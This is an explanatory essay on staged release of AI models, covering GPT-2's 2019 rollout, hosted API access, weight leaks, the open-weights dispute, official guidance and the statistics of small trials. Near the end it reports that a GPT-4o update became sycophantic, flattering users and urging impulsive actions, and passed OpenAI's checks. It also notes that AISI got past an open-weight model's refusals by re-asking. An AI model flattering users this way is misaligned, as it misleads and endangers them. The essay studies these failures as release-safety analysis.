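# Staged release of AI models as a safeguard against harms found after deployment

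## What staged release is, and how GPT-2 began it in 2019

Staged release, which some writers call staged deployment, means widening access to an AI model step by step and deciding before each step whether to take it. A developer might give a new model to its own staff, then to a few hundred outside testers, then to paying customers, and only later to everyone. The idea is that people will use a model in ways its makers did not foresee, and that it is better to discover those uses while few people have it.

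Staged release differs from testing before release, in which the developer controls every use and staff or hired experts try the model on tasks they have thought of in advance. Staged release is meant to catch what they did not think of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a recent example. During limited use inside the company, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

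Staged release also differs from iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of increasingly capable models and applying lessons from each to the next. A company can deploy iteratively while releasing each model to everyone at once, and it can stage the release of a model that has no successor.

Developers can stage a release by publishing a small version of a model before a large one, admitting a narrow audience before a broad one, or switching on risky features late. They can also offer hosted access before publishing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's or a partner's computers, and users reach the model through an application or a programming interface (API). Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without the developer. A developer cannot recall weights once it has published them for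 anyone to download, so any hosted stage has to come first.

Staged release aims to reveal harms that testing missed, allow repair before many people are affected, give others time to adapt, and postpone steps that nobody can undo. A given scheme may serve only some of these aims. For instance, publishing a small model's weights may reveal something about the larger, unreleased model, but the developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

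### The release of GPT-2

The practice got its name from the release of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. It could continue an opening passage for a page or more, and about half its attempts on familiar topics were reasonable. It came in four sizes, measured in parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. OpenAI published the smallest model and withheld the other three, along with the training data and training code.

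The company feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, automate abusive or fake posts on social media, and produce spam and phishing messages. It called its decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

At that point there was no announced plan of stages. OpenAI moved from withholding the model to a "staged release" only in May, as MIT Technology Review reported that summer. The May update defined the term as "the gradual release of a family of models over time", with time after each step to judge its effects. The steps were these (OpenAI at first gave slightly lower parameter counts for the smaller models):

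| Date (2019) | Largest public model | Published alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Research paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A model contract for sharing models with researchers, a first report |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, an updated report |

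*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account of the nine months. Alongside the public releases, OpenAI gave four research groups early access to the larger models. Cornell University studied whether readers believe machine-written news. The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied use by extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied statistical detection of machine-written text. The standard contract required partners to report every four weeks and to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submission. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. Its staff also monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns.

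### What the stages revealed

The Cornell work appeared in full a year later in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, by Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), the last of whom worked at OpenAI. The paper reports three experiments. In the first, the researchers gave GPT-2 the opening of a New York Times story about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had it write the rest. They discarded outputs with obvious errors of grammar, fact or logic, reasoning that a propagandist would do the same. According to their methodological appendix, 100 to 125 people recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then rated each text. About 66% found the hand-picked texts from the 355-million-parameter model credible. Around 75% found those from the two larger models credible, which Solaiman and colleagues describe as statistically similar to the result for the real article.

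A follow-up removed the human selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, a program removed stray advertisements and similar text, and 200 people per model scored the results for believability, accuracy and clarity. On a scale of 1 to 10, the models averaged 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, from smallest to largest. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant, which OpenAI cited in November as a reason for releasing the largest model.

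There are reasons to doubt that inference. It relies on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already make possible, and the existing tool here was a model OpenAI had published three months before. Text from the largest model was significantly more credible than text from the 355-million-parameter model. A developer that compares each stage only with the previous one can end up releasing a much riskier model even if each comparison shows only a small increase in risk. The ratings also concern a single news story, and they measure credibility rather than influence. In the published study, reading the texts did little to change people's views on policy.

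The staged release gave a clearer warning about detection. OpenAI's simple classifier, which looks only at the frequency of words and word pairs, correctly distinguished GPT-2's unrestricted output from human text 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. A stronger detector, which OpenAI built by further training the language model RoBERTa, reached about 95% on the largest model. Even at that accuracy, most flags would be false if machine-written posts were rare. If the detector erred 5% of the time in both directions and one post in a hundred were machine-written, then among 10,000 posts it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 human posts, so about five in six flags would be false. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy.

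The Middlebury group showed that adapting GPT-2 to an ideology took little effort. Its researchers collected texts from four ideologies: manifestos of white-supremacist killers, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, Marxist-Leninist works and anarchist writings. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on each set, training it further on those texts alone, and then had each version complete a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. The outputs used the vocabulary of their sources, and an algorithm that sorts texts by topic separated them largely by ideology. In a small test, fine-tuning also sharply reduced the accuracy of an existing detector. So before the last release OpenAI knew that the model could produce propaganda and that detectors would miss much of it.

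OpenAI released the model anyway, in part because nobody seemed to be misusing the earlier ones. Solaiman and colleagues report "minimal evidence of misuse". OpenAI's staff found people discussing misuse on the forums, but they found no malicious code and only a few explicit plans, mostly from people who understood little of the technology. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute it to press coverage of the February announcement, so OpenAI's own warning about misuse had prompted some of the discussion.

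This finding cannot show that staging worked, because there was no comparison case in which GPT-2 was released all at once. The forums could equally have been quiet because the delay discouraged abuse or because the model was not much use to spammers, who would still have had to check and correct its output by hand. OpenAI's report sorts possible attackers into the unskilled, those with moderate programming ability, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. It concedes that the activities of the last group, which OpenAI had most reason to worry about, are very hard to observe. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, and it expected staging to affect mainly the first two groups. The monitoring also ended before the largest model was public, so the finding is not direct evidence about that model's misuse.

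### The critics and the replicators

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the response of academic language researchers as largely negative. They held that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could have no reason to withhold it except to win media attention. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, recalled that one AI publication wrote an open letter urging release. Journalists had also received a demonstration of the full model while most researchers had only the small one, which made the reaction worse. OpenAI answered that the field would eventually need norms for publishing risky work and that someone had to try one out. The evidence does not settle whether OpenAI was seeking publicity, but its motive does not determine whether withholding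 the model was a useful precaution.

A more practical complaint was that secrecy obstructed science, because other laboratories could not reproduce the results without the code and training details. *How to Share Dangerous AI* records this objection being made at the time. OpenAI responded with the partnerships and published about 250,000 sample outputs for each model and setting, so that outsiders could study detection without the weights. The partnerships did not scale well because each required long negotiation, and Solaiman and colleagues conclude that no standard way of sharing a model had emerged.

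Rowan Zellers of the University of Washington argued that withholding models weakens defence. His team had built Grover, a model that both writes fake news and detects it, and in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* he reported that it recognised its own articles with 92% to 97% accuracy. He argued that the best detector is a strong generator, so defenders need the generator's weights. Attackers would gain little from the release, in his view, because the largest Grover cost only $35,000 to train and a serious adversary could afford a bigger model. Solaiman and colleagues replied that release enables misuse as well as defence, and that the defences are imperfect. They also found evidence against Zellers's premise, since RoBERTa, which does not generate text, detected GPT-2's output better than a GPT-2 model of equal capacity did. Training RoBERTa to do this required samples of GPT-2's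 output, which a developer can publish without releasing the weights.

Despite their disagreement, the two camps released their models in similar ways. Zellers's team published only the smaller Grover models and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that had applied for it, an approach partly inspired by OpenAI's. Zellers called the vetting slow and disliked that his team had made up the rules alone.

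Replication was the harder problem, because others could publish an equivalent model while OpenAI held its own back. OpenAI had acknowledged in February that others could rebuild the model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for discussion. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish his own full-size version on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He held it back after discussions with researchers.

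In August 2019, after OpenAI's third step, two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, and their colleagues released the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2* reports that the copy scored similarly to the original on most of the texts they tried. Neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted Grover's published code and estimated that training cost about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google had provided. They justified the release by arguing that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, that copying it was plainly not hard, and that defenders needed such models. In 2023 the text collection they assembled for the project was still drawing close to 500,000 downloads a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

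The delay for a model of GPT-2's full size therefore lasted about six months, not nine. By November other laboratories had also released larger models, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. By then, withholding the full model no longer kept any capability from a determined person. The delay did allow time for some detection research, a few partner studies and a debate, and how much these were worth depends on how dangerous one thinks the model was.

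### The quarrel over the lesson

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, OpenAI wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any mental task a person can, to arrive in one sudden jump. In that case, the only way to prepare is to treat today's weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress, in which developers make the next system safe by learning from the use of the current one, and therefore favored iterative deployment.

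Miles Brundage, who helped plan the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI before leaving, objected publicly. In posts that Nolan quotes, he wrote that the 2019 release was fully consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, he said, and none of this rested on a belief in sudden AGI. He worried more about the burden of proof, arguing that if the company remembers GPT-2 as a false alarm, it will come to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it holds anything back.

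The documents of 2019 support Brundage's account of the motive more than OpenAI's later one. In its February announcement, OpenAI cited spam, impersonation and disinformation as its reasons and did not mention a leap to AGI. It did present the decision as practice for concerns that "may grow over time", which partly supports its later account, but the phrase describes gradual change. Brundage's account is slightly oversimplified too, since releasing in increments became policy only in May. GPT-2 fits both labels, because it was one family of models released in stages and also a series of increasingly capable models, each of which informed the decision about the next.

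The disagreement matters because the two practices require different amounts of caution. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each differs little from the last, and he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would fit that pattern. The company had not given up restriction altogether. The same 2025 text says that OpenAI may limit riskier models to trusted users or controlled settings, and its earlier statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that the balance of benefit and risk could shift enough to change its deployment plans.

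Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, took a third position in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He argued that the fears about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight, because in February 2019 nobody knew what a model like that would do in the world, and that the point of going slowly was to find out while it could still be turned off. He seems right about the fears, but OpenAI could not have turned GPT-2 off, because it published weights at every stage. If the 355-million-parameter model had proved very useful to fraudsters, the company could have withheld the next model but could not have withdrawn the one already released.

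## Hosted models, leaks and the dispute over open weights, 2020 to 2023

OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, private. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and in June 2020 the company began offering it through an API. OpenAI had staged GPT-2's release by publishing progressively larger versions of the model, but it staged GPT-3's by gradually giving more people access to the API.

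In its launch post, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for hosting the model. Sales would pay for research, few organisations could afford to run such a large model themselves, and the company could respond to misuse by changing who had access. Only the last is a safety reason, so it is hard to say how much of the decision was precaution rather than business.

The API opened as a private beta for approved customers and a few research groups, and by September OpenAI had received tens of thousands of requests for access. Customers needed further approval before launching anything they built with the model. Reviewers asked who the end users would be, how the customer would handle misuse and how open-ended the application was. They worried most about applications that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt. By March 2021 more than 300 applications were producing 4.5 billion words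 a day, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*.

OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list that November and credited its progress on safeguards, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions better. It still banned some material, such as adult content, because its systems could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones. The announcement did not specify what level of misuse would have kept the list in place, so outsiders could not judge how far the decision rested on evidence. A year later OpenAI released ChatGPT to the general public with no waiting list, although it had discouraged customers from building open-ended chatbots of this kind.

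### What hosting makes possible, and what it costs

Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) gives the fullest theory of this kind of release. Structured access is a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system that prevents harmful use and stops the user from altering or copying the system to escape the controls. The two parts depend on each other, because a user who holds the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

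Shevlane's main argument is that a model is both information and a tool. A developer who publishes the information cannot control how people use it, because they either know too little to run the model or know enough to do anything with it. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text because they worried about offensive outputs. Users could generate nothing without that code, but those who found a substitute online could use the model without restriction. Hosting lets people use a model without receiving the information behind it, so the developer can allow some uses and block others. By this standard GPT-2 was never under structured access, since OpenAI only chose which files to publish.

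The developer of a hosted model can step in at several points when a user sends a request. Users sign in, so the developer can refuse an account or limit its number of requests. One filter can check the prompt before it reaches the model, and another can check the answer before it reaches the user. The system can log both the prompt and the answer. If the logs show abuse, the developer can block the account, and if many accounts are using the same trick, it can change the filters for everyone at once. If the model itself is the problem, the developer can send every request to an earlier version. The developer can do none of this with a copy running on somebody else's computer. Even with hosting, people share passwords, and a patient user can train an imitation on the model's answers, which is one reason developers set quotas.

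Hosting also puts users' privacy at risk, because the logs that developers can use to detect fraud contain everyone's prompts. Shevlane thinks developers can monitor use in ways that protect privacy, but a model running on the user's own machine need not send the developer any data.

Outside research also depends on the developer's permission. In 2020 OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants for its academic programme, admitted very few, and gave priority to work on fairness and representation, so it was in effect choosing which questions researchers could study. Shevlane suggests that researchers could send their analysis tools to the developer, which would run them on the model and return the results. A developer that can roll back a dangerous model can also withdraw one that a study or a business relies on.

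The broadest objection to hosting is that it concentrates power. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, points out that a few large companies, mostly in Western countries, decide what is acceptable for users everywhere. Shevlane replies that publishing weights gives each person the freedom to use a model but no say over how others use it. He also doubts that the weak would gain most, because an employee cannot use the company's surveillance software to monitor the boss. This is a good reply to the claim that open weights are democratic in themselves, but it does not make hosting companies accountable. OpenAI wrote its own rules for GPT-3, and Shevlane accepts that accountability would require rules set by governments or independent bodies.

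### What early users revealed

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reviews the first two years of the API. The company had prepared mainly for influence operations, meaning organised campaigns to spread misleading political content. It stopped hundreds of actors with a much wider range of aims, including advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of outputs because past propagandists had written long articles. In a pilot study, the limits had little effect on rule-breaking, and the company came to suspect that short posts drawing attention to misleading content were the greater risk.

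Existing benchmarks often missed the problems that OpenAI saw in practice, so the company built its own classifiers for hate speech, self-harm and other content, and used them to clean the training data of later models. Staged release worked as intended here, because OpenAI learned from real use that an earlier assumption was wrong and acted on it.

The finding about misuse is weaker than it looks because it covers only the people OpenAI caught, and OpenAI did not estimate how much misuse it had missed. As with GPT-2, state agencies would have been the hardest to observe, and spam may have outnumbered propaganda partly because spam is easier to detect.

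Microsoft began a preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023 and found problems within a week. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that selected people in more than 169 countries had used the preview that week, and that 71% of ratings for the AI's answers were positive. But in conversations of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked into a tone Microsoft had not intended. Microsoft thought that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that it tended to mirror the user's tone. The company had not fully foreseen that people would chat with a search engine for entertainment, some for two hours at a time.

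Microsoft limited Bing Chat users to 5 exchanges per conversation and 50 per day on 17 February 2023, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). When it announced the limits, Microsoft said that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. At that rate, a tester who looked at 100 conversations chosen at random would have about a 37% chance of seeing none that long (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A small test can therefore easily miss rare behaviour that a large preview finds, unless the testers already know to look for it.

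The cap avoided the fault without fixing it, but Microsoft could apply it to every user at once, which would have been impossible with published weights. Microsoft then loosened the cap in steps. It removed the waiting list on 4 May (Microsoft, 2023), and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) reported that the limit was 30 exchanges per conversation by 1 June.

### How the stages collapsed

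Developers who planned to share weights had much less control. In August 2022 the start-up Stability AI was preparing to publish Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* describes a first stage in which more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day and approved researchers could obtain the weights. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began. The AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* records that users of the forum 4chan reportedly made pornographic fakes of celebrities with the leaked model, and dates the incident to 17 August. The model could run on an ordinary gaming graphics card.

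The official release came on 22 August, according to Willison (2022) in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, so the leak shortened an already very brief stage by only about five days. Solaiman notes that serious research on a model's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years, so the stage would have revealed little about those effects even without the leak.

Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, without a hosted stage. In February 2023 it began sending the weights to researchers it approved case by case, and about a week later someone posted a download link on 4chan. Solaiman had warned shortly before the leak that vetting is unreliable for downloadable models, because the developer cannot see what recipients do with the files.

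The chance of a leak grows with the number of people who receive the weights. If each recipient independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak is about 0.4% with four recipients, the number of groups that had early access to GPT-2, and 63% with a thousand. Hosting avoids this problem because users never receive a file, although people can still get into a restricted service without permission, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026.

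### How much delay is useful

These cases suggest a rule for how long staging can keep a capability out of general circulation:

useful delay = the shortest of (planned delay, time to a leak, time until someone else releases an equivalent)

A copy, a leak or a rival's release can end the delay at any time after the first stage begins. The planned delay for GPT-2 was nine months, but the Brown students' copy appeared after six. Leaks ended the delay for Stable Diffusion and LLaMA. For DALL·E 2, OpenAI's own image generator, a rival did. DALL·E 2 went from 200 selected users in March 2022 to 1.5 million in September, when OpenAI ended the waiting list (*DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022). By then, people had been able to run Stable Diffusion at home for a month.

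The rule gives an upper limit, since a delay helps only if somebody uses the time. It also applies only to withholding a capability. A developer can still use a preview like Bing's to find faults in a product after rivals have released something equivalent.

A developer today might plan to restrict a new model to vetted users for 180 days. How soon an equivalent appears depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Raschka (2026) estimated this gap on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. For each open-weight model, he counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model matched its score on a combined index of benchmarks and the release of the open weights. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, appeared on 4 November, 64 days after its closed equal. By 3 December that score was 93 days old, but the 64-day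 figure is the right one for the rule because it measures how long the closed model's lead lasted.

If nothing leaks, the useful delay is then 64 days. For the other 116 days, the delay keeps the capability only from people who do not download the rival model. If the weights leak after 12 days, as Stable Diffusion's did, the useful delay is 12 days. The lead might last somewhat longer for a restricted model, since Raschka counts from public release and competitors cannot easily study a model they cannot use.

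Other estimates are mostly longer. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which suggests that public tests understate the lag.

The lag that matters most is the one in the capability the developer is worried about. For hacking skills, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, gives a lag long enough for the whole 180 days to be useful. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put the lag at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A careful developer would plan around a lag of four months, or about 120 days.

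### The dispute over open weights

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that the case for restricting open weights has rested on thin evidence. Showing that an open model can write a phishing email proves little if existing tools write one equally well and spam filters catch both. They ask anyone who alleges a danger to specify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, and then show how much risk open weights add and how hard that added risk would be to defend against. When they applied this test to published work on threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found too little evidence to establish the marginal risk of open weights.

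They also stress that openness brings innovation, competition, transparency and a wider spread of decision-making power. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It also describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on phones with no signal, where a hosted service would not work.

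Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, agree that openness has done more good than harm for most software and AI so far. They worry that some highly capable models of the near future could pose risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. For those models they favour gradual or restricted release, and they look for other ways to get the benefits of openness, such as giving outside researchers privileged access.

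The two papers disagree more about who must supply the evidence than about the facts. Demanding proof of marginal risk is reasonable when similar weights are already public, because withholding another set changes little. It is much less reasonable for the first model with a dangerous capability, because the best evidence would come from watching what people do with the weights after release, when nobody could take them back.

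Hosting a model first can provide some evidence before its weights are published, but a lack of reported problems during that stage does not show that publication would be safe. Hosted users know that the developer may be watching, and they face safeguards that no longer apply once the weights are published. When AISI tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

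The argument continues in much the same terms. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, says that open systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos, of the risk-assessment group SaferAI, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. If he is right, a head start of two to four months helps defenders, but many will not be ready when it ends.

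Both camps complained that developers choose their own early users. A 2021 proposal would have given that choice to a neutral board. Shevlane's version is a shared hosting platform whose expert staff would decide who may use which capabilities. The platform could also serve universities that cannot afford to host models themselves. Under either arrangement, the Grover team would not have had to make up its own rules in 2019. But a board has no power over a rival that publishes an equivalent model, and if the board distributes weights, any group it approves could leak them.

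## Official guidance and the limits of a small trial, 2024 to 2025

In 2024 and 2025 the US government, the European Union and an industry body all wrote guidance that includes staged release. All of it lets the developer choose the stages, the early users and when to move to the next stage.

### What the guidance recommends

The most detailed American text is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft by the US AI Safety Institute. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The draft covers the misuse of large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten public safety.

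NIST's appendix of possible safeguards includes an entry headed "Release the model in stages". It suggests offering a model through an API to learn about its effects before publishing the weights, because developers have very few ways to roll back a model or stop people from sharing and altering it once the weights are widely available. NIST also suggests starting with a limited audience and widening it gradually, for example by first working with cybersecurity professionals to fix bugs. Other entries list rollback as a response to detected misuse, and iterative deployment as a way to learn from weaker systems.

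Under the draft's Practice 5.3, a developer whose safeguards do not manage the risk adequately should consider changing or delaying the release. NIST suggests forms of release that yield real-world evidence "without presenting significant misuse risks". It also suggests a margin of safety between the risk a developer has estimated and the risk that may appear in practice. Attackers keep learning how to get more out of a model and bypass its safeguards, so a release that only just meets the developer's risk limit on the first day may exceed it later. The margin should be larger for risks that are more severe or less certain.

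The guidance is voluntary, and NIST appears never to have finished it. The agency published the second draft on 15 January 2025 and took comments until 15 March, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Five days after publication, President Trump revoked the executive order that had supplied the draft's definition of a dual-use model. A list of current drafts that NIST updated on 2 March 2026 still included the document. This is weak evidence that the draft was never finalized, because the list also included the July 2024 draft it replaced, but NIST's news listing shows no final version either.

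Several groups wanted firmer rules for the release decision. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models: Comments on the Initial Public Draft*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI gave their personal views. They wanted developers of the most capable models to prepare a safety case before deployment, meaning a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Because nobody can reverse an open release, they also asked developers not to publish the weights of any model more capable than all existing ones. Under that rule, a model with a new dangerous capability would always have a hosted stage first.

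They also argued that estimates of the probability and severity of harm are still too unreliable to base release decisions on. They preferred thresholds based on a model's capabilities and whether its safeguards are adequate for those capabilities. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) likewise put risk thresholds first among its five proposed changes.

The practices in the second draft do not include a safety case, and the wording on release is softer than in the first. In the first draft, NIST told developers to pursue a deployment only if they had adequately managed its misuse risk, and otherwise to consider modifying, delaying or cancelling it. The second draft's Practice 5.3 no longer mentions cancelling, although the appendix still lists stopping development as an option.

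The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, asked for independent evaluators to have access to models before deployment. It also objected to developers indiscriminately reading users' conversations as a form of monitoring, and recommended techniques that show developers only anonymised, aggregated prompts. This would protect users, but it could make a trial less likely to detect rare harms, since one that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 is easy to miss in aggregated data.

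The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes the practices of the Forum's members, which are leading AI developers. Its two paragraphs on staged deployment class the practice as a form of access control, alongside identity checks and limits on what a model can do on a computer. In its example, a developer first gives access to a few outside users or research partners under strict monitoring agreements, then to verified commercial customers with specific uses, then to academics with suitable credentials, and eventually to the public, with each stage supplying data for the next.

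The Forum mentions drawbacks of controlling access in general, but none specific to staging. Security checks can hinder legitimate research, identity checks reduce privacy, and detailed monitoring may be unsuitable for users who handle classified information.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that make general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, and in July 2025 the European Commission published a code that companies can follow to show they comply. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers only models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. It includes staged access among its examples of safeguards. A developer might limit the API to vetted users, widen access based on monitoring, or withhold the weights at first.

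These are examples of measures that "may be appropriate", in the words of the law firm BCLP, so a company can follow the Code without staging a release. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company can also reject the Code and show another way that it complies with the Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a company that signs must decide in advance what levels of risk it will accept and release a model only if the model meets all of them. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks before putting the model on the market. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalling models, were due to begin in August 2026.

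None of these texts specifies how long a stage should last, how many users it should include or what result should allow the developer to move on. The EU Code comes closest. It requires signatories to set criteria for acceptable risk, but each company sets its own, and no separate criteria apply each time access is widened. Gilbert + Tobin, another law firm, summarises the European sequence as wider access after successful monitoring, but the Code does not define when monitoring counts as successful.

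Leaving the numbers out is defensible, because a writing assistant and a model that could help design a pathogen need different trials, and NIST acknowledges that methods for measuring misuse risk are immature. But without any numbers, a company can give a model to a few friendly customers for a day and call that a staged release, and outsiders have no agreed standard on which to base an objection.

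### What a clean trial can show

Some of the missing numbers follow from simple probability. Suppose a model causes a certain harm in a fraction p of conversations. The chance that one conversation is free of the harm is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent conversations are all free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore:

chance of seeing the harm at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a harm occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a trial of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of showing it. A developer would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance.

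The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate of harm after a trial in which nothing went wrong. With 95% confidence, a developer can rule out any rate that would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no harm in the trial. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a limit of roughly p = 3/n. After 10,000 conversations without harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or 30,000 cases in 100 million conversations.

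| Conversations in the trial | Chance of seeing a harm that occurs once in 100,000 | Upper limit on the rate if the trial is clean | Cases at that rate in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 3 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |

A developer could use this arithmetic to decide how fast to widen access. If a stage of n conversations produces no cases, the upper limit implies up to about 3m/n cases in a following stage of m conversations. A developer that expands tenfold at each step therefore risks up to about 30 cases before it can review the results. Going straight from 10,000 conversations to 100 million risks up to about 30,000. Four tenfold steps also reach 100 million, and the developer can stop after any of them.

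Staged release suits harms that are tolerable in small numbers. It is no use for preventing a model from helping someone build a biological weapon. Even one case may be unacceptable, so the developer needs strong evidence of safety before the first stage begins.

The figures also depend on the trial resembling later use. If a hundred testers each hold 100 conversations, the 10,000 conversations are not independent observations. Suppose a model is dangerous only to people in a mental health crisis, and one user in 1,000 is in such a crisis. There is about a 90% chance that none of the hundred testers is in crisis (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), in which case more conversations with them will not reveal the problem.

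A developer vets trial users to exclude people who would misuse the model, so finding no misuse among them is almost no evidence about misuse by the public. This limits the usefulness of NIST's advice to look for real-world evidence without significant misuse risk, because a developer learns less about attackers when its early users are safer. Vetted users can still expose faults that do not depend on bad intentions, such as the confused answers Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave in long conversations.

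To learn about attackers, a developer has to employ people to imitate them. NIST recommends giving these testers, known as red teams, at least as much information as a real attacker would have. Developers can also make the red teams' task easier, to compensate for real attackers having more time or resources.

The arithmetic also holds only if someone recognises the harm when it occurs. If a developer's checks catch only one case in ten, the developer needs about 3 million conversations, rather than 300,000, for a 95% chance of noticing a harm that occurs once in 100,000. A larger trial will not help if the checks record the harm as a success.

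### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into this last problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how the update passed the company's checks.

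The update's results in automated evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their responses with those of other users. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and launched the update.

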